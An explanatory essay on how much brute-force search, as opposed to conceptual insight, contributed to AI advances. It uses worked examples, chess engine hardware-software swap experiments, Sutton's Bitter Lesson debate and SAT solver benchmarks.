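# How far brute-force search has substituted for insight in AI breakthroughs

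## What search and insight mean, and how their shares can be measured

Many artificial intelligence programs solve problems by trying possibilities. A chess program examines sequences of moves, a theorem prover examines chains of proof steps, and a system for designing neural networks builds many networks and keeps the best. Researchers have disagreed for decades about how much this can achieve on its own, and how much of AI's progress came instead from ideas that made most of the trying unnecessary. The answer matters for forecasts because more computing power should bring further advances at a roughly predictable price if large numbers of trials explain past ones, but not necessarily if those advances depended on rare ideas.

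Search means generating candidates and keeping those that score best or pass a test. A candidate may be a move, a program, a design or a proof, and the search space is the set of all candidates a search could generate. A verifier is a procedure that checks a candidate automatically, such as a test suite for software or a proof checker for mathematics. Without one, a person has to judge every candidate, and the search can go no faster than that person can judge them. Brute-force search succeeds mainly by trying many candidates, with little guidance about which to try. In guided search, a rule or a learned model decides which candidates to try first and which to skip. The older word for such guidance is "heuristic", which a National Academy of Sciences memoir of the AI pioneer Allen Newell (2024) describes as "the art of guided search".

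Insight means a conceptual advance that reduces the number of candidates a search must try, or that makes a problem searchable at all. A person or a machine may supply it. Insight and search can overlap, since someone who finds a better way to describe a problem may have tried a dozen worse ones first.

A standard puzzle shows how an insight can replace search. It asks whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two adjacent squares, can cover a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed. A program could try every arrangement. But the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and every domino covers one of each. This proves, without trying any arrangement, that no covering exists. Blind enumeration uses no such insight, and most working systems combine some insight with some search. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself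 chess and Go by playing against itself, learned which moves deserved attention and then still searched among them.

### A worked example: the combination lock

A lock with n digits has 10^n possible codes, so a burglar who tries them blindly needs up to 10^n tries. Suppose the lock clicks when the first half of the code is right. A burglar who notices the click can find the first half in at most 10^(n/2) tries and the second half in at most 10^(n/2) more, for a total of at most 2 × 10^(n/2).

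| Digits | Blind tries | Tries with the halves tested separately | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10,000 | 200 | 50-fold |
| 8 | 100 million | 20,000 | 5,000-fold |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 2 million | 500,000-fold |

At a thousand tries a second, opening the eight-digit lock blindly takes up to 28 hours, while using the click takes at most 20 seconds. For the twelve-digit lock, the click cuts the maximum from 32 years to 33 minutes.

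No single percentage describes how much the idea contributed to the burglary, because its value depends on the size of the problem. With an eight-digit code, a machine 5,000 times faster would have done just as well as the click. With a twelve-digit code, that faster machine would still need more than two days. Even with the idea, 20,000 possibilities remain to be tried for the eight-digit code. When two causes multiply each other's effect, as the idea and the search do here, any division of credit between them rests on a convention.

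Small changes to the story move the burglar along the scale. If the lock clicks at every correct digit, the burglar can find the eight digits one at a time, in at most 80 tries. This method depends on the verifier, which here is the lock. It would be useless against a lock that only opens or stays shut, because such a lock gives no sign that half a code is right. A burglar who starts with birthdays is doing guided search. The worst case is still 100 million tries, but the typical case improves if owners tend to choose dates.

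### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers can compare an insight with a faster machine by expressing the improvement from each in compute, the number of elementary operations spent. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) does this for techniques that improve a language model after its main training, such as giving it a calculator. It measures the performance of a model trained with an amount of compute C, both with and without the technique. It then estimates C′, the training compute the model would need to reach the higher performance without the technique. The compute-equivalent gain is C′ divided by C.

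One of the cases Davidson and colleagues studied was Toolformer, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) whose developers had taught it to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 had taken 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain from tools on those benchmarks was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. They could give only a lower bound because they relied on published results and ran no experiments. They also warned that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make a technique as useful overall as five times the training compute, since a calculator helps with arithmetic while a larger training run tends to help with nearly everything.

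They calculated each gain at whatever scale the technique's inventors had used, and the lock suggests why that matters. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replaced the single number with a function. If an old method uses compute C, and a new method matches it with C/f(C), then f(C) is the gain at that level of compute. For the lock, the old method costs C = 10^n and the new one costs 2√C, so

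f(C) = C / (2√C) = √C / 2.

The gain grows with the square root of the budget, which makes the improvement scale-dependent. Doubling the speed of the dial, by contrast, gives the burglar a gain of 2 on every lock, however long the combination. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly distinguishes compute-dependent from compute-independent advances, and classifies an algorithm by comparing it with its predecessor at a baseline level of compute and at a higher one.

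Scale-dependence makes progress over time harder to measure. Suppose burglars face longer locks every year and always use the click. Their advantage over blind enumeration grows each year, even though their method is the same as last year's and nobody has had a new idea since the first. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the rate of algorithmic progress in language models likewise depends on which algorithm is used as the reference.

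### Where the compute goes and where the ideas come from

A developer can use compute to find a single answer, train a model, or test research ideas, and these uses can substitute for one another. In one technique that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, a model writes 100 candidate solutions to a mathematics problem, a second model rates them, and the system submits the highest-rated one. This improved performance on a mathematics benchmark by more than a 26-fold increase in training compute would have. Training the second model took about 0.05% as much compute as the original training run, but producing each answer took about 200 times as much compute as before. Someone who looked only at training compute would therefore attribute the large gain to a clever idea and miss the search used to produce each answer.

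Research experiments are easier to overlook. A laboratory may train hundreds of small models to choose the design for one large run, and the compute figure for the finished system leaves all of them out. A design that looks like the product of insight may have been selected through many unreported trials.

Ideas can be hidden in the same way. Suppose an engineer notices the click, builds a device that tests the halves of a code separately, and gives it to a program, which then enumerates 20,000 codes with no insight of its own. Someone who looked only at the program would call this brute force and miss the engineer's idea, which saved 99.98% of the work. In real projects, people choose the search space (what the system can propose) and the score (what counts as better), and most of the insight may lie in those choices. The system's insight should therefore be counted separately from that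 of the people who set up its search, and a study that varies only the system can provide little evidence about the people's share.

### Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" and the replies to it

The best-known claim about computation and ideas in AI comes from Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) writes that over 70 years of research "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", by a large margin, because the cost of computation kept falling exponentially. He names two such methods, search and learning. His evidence is four short histories, of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, in which he finds the same pattern. Researchers build their own knowledge of the domain into a system, which is satisfying and helps in the short term. Later this stops helping and even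 gets in the way, and the breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that scales up search and learning.

Sutton accepts that human knowledge can improve AI systems, but denies that it keeps improving them. He writes that knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other", but that in practice they tend to, since time spent on one is time not spent on the other. The phrase "brute force" appears in his essay as a complaint by the losing side in computer chess. Learning also differs from search, because most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts one network in small steps that reduce its errors, rather than by generating thousands of networks and keeping only the best. Sutton groups learning with search because both can use enormous amounts of computation. Evidence that training compute mattered therefore supports his argument, but does not show that brute-force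 search produced the breakthroughs.

Sutton's distinction also differs from the one between search and insight. He contrasts knowledge of a particular domain, such as the value of a rook or the shape of the human vocal tract, with general methods, which somebody has to invent. He argues that developers should instead build in "meta-methods" that can discover the world's complexity. A new meta-method is an insight by any reasonable definition, so the essay can be read as advice about which insights last.

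The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human ingenuity had moved rather than disappeared. Deep learning succeeded at labelling images because it used convolutional networks, whose designers had built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in the picture. Brooks argued that making a network learn this too would increase the cost of training by many orders of magnitude. He also described a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Humans don't make this error because they know that stop signs are red. Developers who fix such errors by assembling and labelling enormous training sets are still supplying knowledge, but through the data. Brooks made the same point about people who design network architectures, training procedures and special-purpose chips, and he wanted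 the total cost of any solution counted, including electricity.

Sutton and Brooks largely agree on the facts of computer vision. Sutton's essay grants that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances, but he sees little human knowledge left because researchers threw away their hand-made edge detectors. Brooks replies that the networks would fail without the parts researchers kept. He makes a persuasive case that people still contribute something, but not that they contribute as much as before, since one convolutional design now serves many image tasks for which researchers used to craft features by hand.

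The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen, in notes he described as rapidly written by a non-expert, objected that Sutton's word "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred, and so gives a researcher no guidance about the next decade. He read Sutton's first example, the chess computer Deep Blue, as a hybrid of massive search and expert knowledge. He guessed, admitting he had no evidence, that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. He accepted that AlphaZero supports Sutton in the long run, but objected that Sutton's examples leave out most of computing. In integer factorisation, which means splitting a whole number into primes, better algorithms based on human understanding have contributed far more than faster chips. Nielsen also relayed a remark by the physicist Kyle Cranmer that some problems in lattice field theory, a branch of particle physics, are nearly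 hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable once researchers build in the known symmetries. He concluded that Sutton's lesson is a heuristic to keep in mind, not an argument that always holds. That seems right, because Sutton's essay rests on four chosen cases and measures none of them.

Sutton has since made some of the qualifications more explicit. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that the general "weak methods", search and learning, "have just totally won". But he also said that when deep-learning systems generalize well, the credit belongs to the researchers who fiddled with them until they did: "Humans did it." This is close to Brooks's point, although Sutton draws the opposite conclusion, that the field needs algorithms that produce good generalization automatically. Patel then asked whether the lesson would still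 hold once there were millions of AI systems working as researchers, whose number would grow with compute and who could handcraft solutions. Sutton called the lesson an empirical observation about one 70-year period, which need not hold for the next 70. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast, he said that the essay had never argued against "fancy algorithms" that scale with computation.

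In a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Sutton treated large language models as both an example of the bitter lesson and a counterexample, because they scale with massive computation but also depend on the human knowledge in their training text, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (2026), the language researcher Anna Rogers doubts that the analogy with games carries over to language. A game program can generate as much information as it needs by playing, whereas a language model can generate more examples of what a summary looks like but still depends on people for the facts in it.

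### Six kinds of evidence

Neither the essay nor the replies measure how much computation and ideas each contributed. Researchers have tried to measure this with several kinds of study, and each isolates something different.

- A swap experiment runs old software on new hardware and new software on old hardware, and so separates the contribution of the program from that of the machine.
- A regression fits a long record of performance to the compute behind it, and isolates how much of the improvement rose and fell with compute, though not whether compute caused it.
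- An ablation removes one component from a system and measures how far performance falls, which isolates what that component adds while all the others stay in place.
- A random-search baseline draws candidates at random from the same search space with the same budget, so that any lead a cleverer method has over it comes from the guidance and not from the people who designed the space.
- A count of attempts tracks the success rate as a system generates more candidates, and isolates what extra tries add when the source of the candidates stays the same.
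- A case report reconstructs how people and machines reached a single result, and can locate the point where a decisive idea came in, but cannot tell what would have happened without it.

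## Chess engines: old and new programs on old and new computers

Chess suits swap experiments unusually well. The rules have stayed the same throughout the history of computing, every game ends in a clear result, and many programs from the 1990s still run. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is also the most famous example of "brute force". Whether the label fits depends on how a chess program searches.

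### How a chess program searches

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves. A program can try each of them, then each reply, then each answer to that reply, down to a fixed depth. Programmers call a single move by one side a ply. If every position has b moves, a search d plies deep ends in b^d positions. Hardly any of these are finished games, so the program scores them with an evaluation function, a formula that rates a position without looking further ahead. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* lists the usual components: 100 points for a pawn, 300 to 350 for a knight or bishop, about 500 for a rook and 850 to 1,000 for a queen, with adjustments for factors such as mobility and king safety.

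A rule called minimax carries these scores back up to the current position. On the opponent's turns, the program takes the lowest score, since the opponent is assumed to pick the move that leads to it. On its own turns, it takes the highest. Each available move thus gets the score that best play by both sides would lead to, as far as the program can calculate.

Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer while examining far fewer positions. Suppose a program has found that move A leaves it at least three pawns ahead whatever the opponent does. The first reply it examines to move B leaves it only two pawns ahead. The opponent can choose that reply, so B is worth two pawns at most, and the program can drop B without looking at the other 34 replies. The saving depends on the order of the moves, because a program that examined the weak replies first would have to go through most of them before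 it found the strong one. With perfect ordering, the program tries all 35 moves only at every second level and a single move at the levels between, which cuts b^d positions to about b^(d/2).

| Depth in plies | All positions (35^d) | Alpha-beta at its best (35^(d/2)) | Time for all | Time at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 43,000 | 9 seconds | 0.0002 seconds |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 1.5 million | 3 hours | 0.008 seconds |
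| 10 | 2.8 × 10^15 | 53 million | 160 days | 0.3 seconds |
| 12 | 3.4 × 10^18 | 1.8 billion | 535 years | 9 seconds |

The times are for a search at 200 million positions a second, Deep Blue's average speed. The saving has the same square-root form as the saving from the combination lock's click, so it also grows with the size of the search.

Programs come close to the best case by searching one ply deep, then two, then three, and using the ranking from each round to order the moves in the next. By Regan's estimate, each extra ply then multiplies the work by about 6, a figure called the effective branching factor. A transposition table reduces the work further by storing the scores of positions already searched, so the program can look a score up when a different order of moves leads to the same position.

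Other shortcuts do not guarantee the same answer as a full search. Null-move pruning gives one side an extra move, and if that side still stands badly, the program stops exploring the line. This is unreliable in positions where having to move is a disadvantage, which occur mostly in endgames. Late-move reductions search the top-ranked moves to full depth and the others less deeply, at the risk of finding a subtle checkmate late. Regan credits late-move reductions with bringing the effective branching factor below 2.

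These ideas also increase the benefit of a faster computer. Doubling the speed lets plain minimax search about a fifth of a ply deeper. The gain is two fifths of a ply when the branching factor is 6, and a whole ply when it is 2, although the search then covers far fewer of the possible lines.

The evaluation function changed later than the search. Stockfish, the open-source program that has dominated computer chess for about a decade, used a hand-built formula to score positions until August 2020, when its developers added a small neural network called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"). A move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can update its previous calculation instead of starting again. This lets it score millions of positions a second on an ordinary processor.

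### Deep Blue

Deep Blue was a 30-node IBM supercomputer with 16 special chess chips in each node, according to design slides shown at the processor conference Hot Chips. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) reports that each of the 480 chips could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Together they could search about a billion positions a second, five times the average the machine achieved. Part of the shortfall probably comes from alpha-beta search, which is hard to divide among processors because each cut depends on results from elsewhere in the tree.

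The designers called chip speed "secondary" in their slides. They set out to include every evaluation term found in chess books, plus terms for every known weakness of computer players, and left connections for extra hardware in case new weaknesses turned up. Hsu writes that the team could have built a much faster chip but judged it too risky in the time left before the 1997 match.

The search was also selective. Deep Blue's designers had earlier developed singular extensions, which search deeper wherever one move is much better than all the alternatives, such as the only move that escapes checkmate. They described this as adding selectivity to brute-force search.

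At 200 million positions a second, Deep Blue could search about 36 billion positions in three minutes, a normal allowance for a tournament move. Without pruning, that is not quite enough to look seven plies ahead. Regan cites a chart that puts Deep Blue's depth at 13 plies, so alpha-beta roughly doubled the depth that the special hardware could have reached alone. The chips also encoded human chess knowledge, which Deep Blue used to evaluate the positions. In the terms of the previous section, it was guided search on a huge scale, which supports Nielsen's description of it as a hybrid.

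Deep Blue's builders could not have known how strong speed would make it. In 1990 the computer scientist Hans Berliner and colleagues concluded from self-play experiments that deeper search without more knowledge would not lead to world-championship chess in the foreseeable future. That same year, Hsu and colleagues projected that a search of 14 or 15 plies, with extensions beyond 30, would reach a rating of 3400. Regan judges that Deep Blue's strength fell between the two forecasts.

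### What the swap experiments found

Chess players measure strength in Elo points, which turn the difference between two ratings into a forecast. A player rated x points above an opponent should score this share of the points, with a draw counting as half:

1 / (1 + 10^(−x/400))

A player rated 100 points above an opponent has an expected score of 64%, rising to 76% for a 200-point lead and 91% for a 400-point lead. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so ratings from separate lists are comparable only if the lists share players or use a common anchor. The world chess federation requires a rating of 2500 for the grandmaster title, and the highest rating a human has reached on its scale is Magnus Carlsen's 2882.

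A rating list alone cannot show how much of the progress in chess engines came from better programs and how much from faster computers. The Swedish Chess Computer Association's list goes back to 1984, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the best program's rating rose steadily until 2018, with one notable jump in 2008. That year, the association appears to have introduced a faster computer and a much stronger program, Rybka, at the same time.

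Swapping programs and machines avoids this problem. Regan describes a 2014 test in which a then-current program on a smartphone trounced a program ten years older running on hardware fifty times faster. *Measuring hardware overhang* (hippke, 2020), by a user of the online forum LessWrong, was a more systematic attempt. It used 10,000 matches between Stockfish 8, a 2016 version without a neural network, and slowed-down copies of the same program, with older programs for calibration. It then used benchmarks to match each speed to the year when an ordinary computer could have reached it.

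At full speed on a modern machine, Stockfish 8 rated about 3,400. On a typical home computer of 1997 it would have rated about 3,000, and on a 100 MHz Intel 486 from 1994 it would have matched Kasparov's rating of 2,850. On a similar machine, a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995, Stockfish 8 searches about 6,200 positions a second, roughly 1/30,000 as many as Deep Blue did. hippke estimated that the newer software's advantage over the best home programs of the 1990s was equivalent to two to three orders of magnitude of compute, or about ten years of hardware progress.

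Those figures are accurate to within a factor of a few, which is enough for a gap this large. But hippke simulated the old machines by limiting the number of positions searched, without reducing the memory, which makes the modern program look better than it should. The experiment also didn't test how old software would do on new hardware.

The reverse experiment proved harder. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021) first matched Stockfish 14 against Rebel 6, one of the leading programs of the 1990s, on a modern computer. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, so the match could not measure how much weaker it was. In a more informative comparison, Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times the compute to play as well as Stockfish 13, from 2021 (30 to 35 times, allowing for error). Over the same eight years, good home processors became only about 8 times faster at running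 Stockfish, going from 10 million to 78 million positions a second.

Stockfish 3 gained 189 Elo points when given 8 times the compute. The gap between the two versions was 379 points on a public rating list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests of new versions against old ones, which tend to overstate the gap. hippke divided 189 by each figure and concluded that compute explained 30–50% of the progress and algorithms the rest.

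That division probably gives hardware too much credit. The rating list adjusts its games to a single reference machine, which suggests that the 379 points measure the gap between the programs at equal compute. If so, software accounts for all 379, and the hardware's 189 points should be added to them. The total gain from Stockfish 3 on a 2013 computer to Stockfish 13 on a 2021 computer would then be about 568 points, a third of it from hardware.

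| How the shares are counted | Hardware | Software | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating-list gap as the whole of progress | 189 Elo | 190 Elo | 50% |
| Self-test gap as the whole of progress | 189 Elo | 442 Elo | 30% |
| Rating-list gap as software alone | 189 Elo | 379 Elo | 33% |
| Self-test gap as software alone | 189 Elo | 631 Elo | 23% |
| Doublings of compute | 3 | 5 | 38% |

The last row is the most trustworthy because the Elo figures are inconsistent. Stockfish 3 gained 189 points from its first three doublings of compute, or 63 each. To close a gap of 379 points by the fifth doubling, it would have had to gain 95 from each of the last two, but gains normally shrink with each doubling. The 189 and the 379 probably come from different tests. Counting in doublings avoids this inconsistency, since 32-fold is five doublings and 8-fold is three. Even this result comes from fast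 games of 30 seconds or less, and hippke only assumed that it would hold in slower ones.

### Programs that fit their computers

hippke ran the 2021 experiment in response to a question that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had posed with a prize of up to $10,000 in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021). He split progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. Programmers design for the machines they have. A program written for a large memory and many processor cores may owe part of its lead to those machines, even though a simple comparison would credit all of it to the program.

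Christiano therefore proposed two matches. The first would find how little compute a new program needs to beat an old program running on its original hardware, which measures improvement at the task the old programmers were working on. The second would find how much compute the old program needs to beat the new one running on modern hardware, which measures improvement and adaptation together. He suggested that the new program might win with 1% of the old hardware's compute while the old program might need 10,000 times the new hardware's, and that both would be correct measurements of the same software.

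Christiano used hippke's graphs to compare the contributions of hardware and software at different levels of play. To win the 1995 world computer championship, a team with modern software could have spent about 50 times less on compute than the winner did, and a team with modern hardware could have spent more than 1,000 times less. By that measure, hardware mattered more. Software mattered more for reaching the 2015 standard, because older programs gain so little from each further doubling of compute that no realistic amount of hardware would bring them up to it. In the discussion below Christiano's post, hippke wrote that a doubling adds about 300 Elo points when a program has very little compute, and about 30 after ten doublings.

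Which date to use depends on the question. The 50-fold saving at the old standard is the relevant figure for how much an extra 20 years of software progress would have helped a competitor in 1995. The higher standard is relevant to whether chess engines could have reached today's level on computing power alone, which they could not have.

Christiano also wanted the experiment to leave out knowledge that had taken large computers to produce, such as tables of perfect endgame play. Programs have worked out by brute force the result of every position with up to seven pieces. The resulting tables take up 140 terabytes, and hippke estimated that they add only about 50 Elo points. Neural networks are a much more important example of such knowledge. Stockfish 13 already used one, and hippke's swap counted it as software, although training it took more compute than anyone in 2013 would have used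 on a chess program.

One commenter made this point with an example from Go. A modern Go program running on a single processor core and considering one line of play per move reaches a rank that older programs could not reach on large computing clusters. But the commenter argued that the program's methods are old, and that most of the improvement came because new hardware made neural networks practical. If that is right, a swap experiment can make a gain that depended on new hardware look like a software gain.

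### Learned evaluation and the search behind it

AlphaZero, the self-taught DeepMind program from 2017, did away with both the hand-built evaluation and alpha-beta. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each legal move, along with an estimate of the result. A method called Monte Carlo tree search then builds a tree a position at a time. In each position it follows the move with the highest total of

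Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average result found so far after that move, P is the network's probability for it, N counts the visits to the position, n counts the visits to the move, and c is a constant. A move that the network gives a 40% probability starts with twenty times the bonus of a move at 2%, and the bonus shrinks as the program visits the move. During self-play the network adjusts its probabilities towards the moves that the search came to prefer. A better network then makes for a better search, which in turn provides better examples to learn from.

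AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). At a minute a move, that comes to about 5 million positions against 4 billion. In 100 games AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Its judgement beat Stockfish's enumeration during the games, but much of AlphaZero's search had moved into training, where 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips generated games with a search before every move. AlphaZero also needed far more arithmetic to evaluate each position, so although it searched about 900 times fewer positions than Stockfish, the difference in compute was smaller.

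Training now requires much less computing power. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a program of the same kind from scratch in two and a half days on eight graphics processors. The run took 3.25 million games and an estimated 100 billion search steps. Braun then tested the network with different amounts of search per move against an older version of Stockfish at fixed settings.

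| Search steps per move | Elo in Braun's test |
|---|---|
| None (the network's first choice) | 1,658 |
| 100 | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 |

The first hundred steps added about 800 points, while going from 10,000 to 100,000 added 137. All five players shared the same learned knowledge, so the difference between a decent club player and a superhuman one came entirely from search. But the search worked so well only because the network guided it.

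DeepMind's *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) then tested how strong a program could become without searching during the game. The researchers had Stockfish score 15 billion moves from 10 million human games, and trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the scores. The network scores each legal move once and plays the best. It reached grandmaster level in fast online games against humans, with a rating of 2,895, but only 2,299 against other programs. In the researchers' own tournament, Stockfish and a searching version of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source successor to AlphaZero, finished more than 500 points ahead of it.

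The network could play without searching because Stockfish had already done the searching to produce the scores it was trained on. Producing those scores took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor, or 24 years. The experiment shows that a network can compress much of what search finds into something like intuition. Ruoss and colleagues found that it could not compress all of it, and suggested that closing the gap might take new designs, not only larger networks.

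Better designs did follow. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced a network that treats the 64 squares as its basic units and learns how they relate under the rules of chess, where a bishop can travel between opposite corners in one move. Without search, the network was rated 2,374, against 2,299 for DeepMind's largest network, and used 56 times less compute per move. Most of that saving arises because DeepMind's network scores every legal move separately, which Monroe and colleagues count as 20 evaluations, while theirs can choose a move after one. Per evaluation, the saving is a factor of just under 3. In a cleaner test that varied only how the network represents the board, the new design matched the standard one with about 60% of the compute.

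Monroe and colleagues also found that networks learned to play almost equally well from games by two different kinds of network. They inferred that the strength of the searching player that produced the games matters far more than its design. Search also helps during play. In matches reported in *CHSM8* (2026), the chess model ChessLFM gained about 310 Elo points from its own search but took 30 times as long per move.

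### How strong engines are now

*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that a widely used rating list had Stockfish at 3652 and Leela Chess Zero at 3444 on 19 April 2026. Both engines combine search with learned evaluation. The Chessformer design added more than 100 Elo points to Leela, which then beat Stockfish in several events of the Top Chess Engine Championship, the main computer tournament. Stockfish has since won its 19th title there, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*.

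On the fastest current hardware, Stockfish 18 searches over 500 million positions a second, according to the Stockfish team. That is only two and a half times Deep Blue's average in 1997, so the difference in strength between the two programs comes almost entirely from how they choose and score positions rather than how many they search. The software has also kept improving. Stockfish's developers say that version 17, from 2024, produces analysis of the same quality as version 14, from 2021, at least six times faster.

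The latest Stockfish releases improved largely through the neural network. Version 18 was up to 46 Elo points stronger than version 17, with a refined search and a network that receives information about which pieces are under threat. Version 19, released in September 2026, gained up to 44 more. The Stockfish team credits new inputs that describe pairs of pawns and better training on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a strong network from Leela, a program descended from AlphaZero. Stockfish still uses its own fast alpha-beta search.

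People proposed these changes, but automated test games determined which ones were kept. According to Monroe and colleagues, the Stockfish project uses thousands of processor cores to test more than 10,000 possible improvements a year by playing the changed program against the current one. This is a search over programs with game results as the verifier, and later statistical work has used the project's records to estimate the returns to such effort. A swap experiment measures only the finished version, so it attributes the gains from all that testing to better software.

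## SAT solvers: better algorithms against faster machines

For Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, researchers can also run old programs on new computers and new programs on old ones. Competitions for SAT programs, called solvers, began in 1992, and solvers have used the same file format since 1993. None of the solvers compared below relies on a large trained neural network, so gains from training compute can't be mistaken for better software, as they could in chess. Developers do, however, tune their solvers on past competition problems.

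A SAT problem has variables, each of which is true or false, and clauses such as "p or not-q", which list alternatives of which at least one must hold. The question is whether any assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. With n variables there are 2^n assignments. For 100 variables that is about 10^30, and a computer checking a billion a second would need 40 trillion years to try them all.

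Engineers use SAT solvers to check chips and software. They write the conditions for a fault as clauses, and if no assignment of the variables satisfies them, the fault cannot occur. To show this, a solver must rule out all 2^n assignments of n variables. Nobody knows a method that is fast on every SAT problem, but *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023) reports that solvers routinely handle practical problems with tens of thousands of variables.

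### Backtracking, and learning from dead ends

The following formula has six variables, and so 64 possible assignments:

1. not-p or x or y
2. not-p or x or not-y
3. not-p or not-x or y
4. not-p or not-x or not-y
5. q or r or s
6. not-q or not-r or not-s

If p is true, clauses 1 to 4 forbid every combination of x and y, so p must be false. A person can see this by reading the four clauses together, but a program needs a procedure to discover it.

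The standard procedure until the late 1990s was DPLL, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. It picks a variable, tries a value, and then applies unit propagation, which finds clauses with only one alternative left and makes that alternative true. Suppose the program takes the variables in the order p, q, r, s, x and tries "true" first. It sets p, q and r to true, and clause 6 forces s to be false. It then sets x to true, so clause 3 forces y to be true, and clause 4 fails. The program returns to its latest choice and makes x false. Now clause 1 forces y to be true, and clause 2 fails.

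Next the program changes r and runs into the same two dead ends. Clauses 5 and 6 allow six combinations of q, r and s, so it reaches 12 dead ends before it gives up on p being true. (DPLL also has a shortcut for variables that appear with only one sign, which this example leaves out.)

Conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL, adds an analysis of each dead end. At the first one, clause 3 forced y to be true and clause 4 then failed. Neither clause contains q, r or s. If y is true, clause 4 requires not-p or not-x, and if y is false, clause 3 requires the same. The solver therefore adds a new clause, "not-p or not-x", and jumps straight back to p without trying other values of q and r. With p true, the new clause forces x to be false, and clauses 1 and 2 produce a second dead end. Combining clauses 1 and 2 with the learned clause leaves "not-p". The solver sets p to false and soon finds a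 solution, after two dead ends instead of 12.

A learned clause with k alternatives rules out one in 2^k of all assignments, however many variables there are. In the example, "not-p or not-x" eliminates 16 of the 64 assignments and "not-p" eliminates 32. If the formula had 20 unconstrained variables in place of q, r and s, DPLL could reach about two million dead ends before changing p, while CDCL would still need only two. Clause learning is a scale-dependent improvement, like the click of the combination lock.

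It also has a cost, because a solver may learn millions of clauses and has to keep checking them. Much of the later progress consisted of making this cheaper:

- Watched literals save most of the checking. The solver watches two alternatives in each clause and looks at the clause again only when one of them becomes false. Backtracking then requires no updating at all.
- Restarts abandon all current choices but keep the learned clauses, so that an unlucky early choice does not trap the search.
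- Preprocessing simplifies the formula before the search. In one common form, the solver removes a variable by combining each clause that contains it with each clause that contains its opposite, provided that the number of clauses does not grow.
- Inprocessing applies such simplifications during the search, when the solver can also use what it has learned.

Solvers also delete learned clauses that seem unlikely to help, and choose variables that appeared in recent conflicts. These rules of thumb guide a CDCL solver's search, even though it can, in principle, cover every assignment.

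### Twenty years of software against twenty years of hardware

To compare progress in algorithms with progress in hardware, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran solvers from 1996–2003 and from 2016–2019 on both a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999 and a server bought in 2019 (*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, 2020). Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 problems.

The first version of the experiment was seriously flawed because it did not check the solvers' answers. Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023), in *The SAT Museum*, call it "bogus". They found that an old solver, zChaff, had declared an unsatisfiable problem satisfiable within 0.1 seconds, without making a single decision. Another, Grasp, gave the same wrong answer. After they reported this, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider checked the answers in an extended version, dated February 2021. They dropped Grasp, which misread its input, and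 zChaff, which gave nine wrong answers, and added two other solvers from 2003. They also ran the new processor at its base speed of 2.6 GHz instead of the 3 GHz used in the first version.

| Solver | First version, 1999 machine | First version, 2019 machine | Corrected, 1999 machine | Corrected, 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 | – | – |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 | – | – |
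| Jerusat (2003) | – | – | 38 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 | 43 | 96 |
| Forklift (2003) | – | – | 43 | 105 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 | 105 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 | 100 | 184 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 | 72 | 187 |

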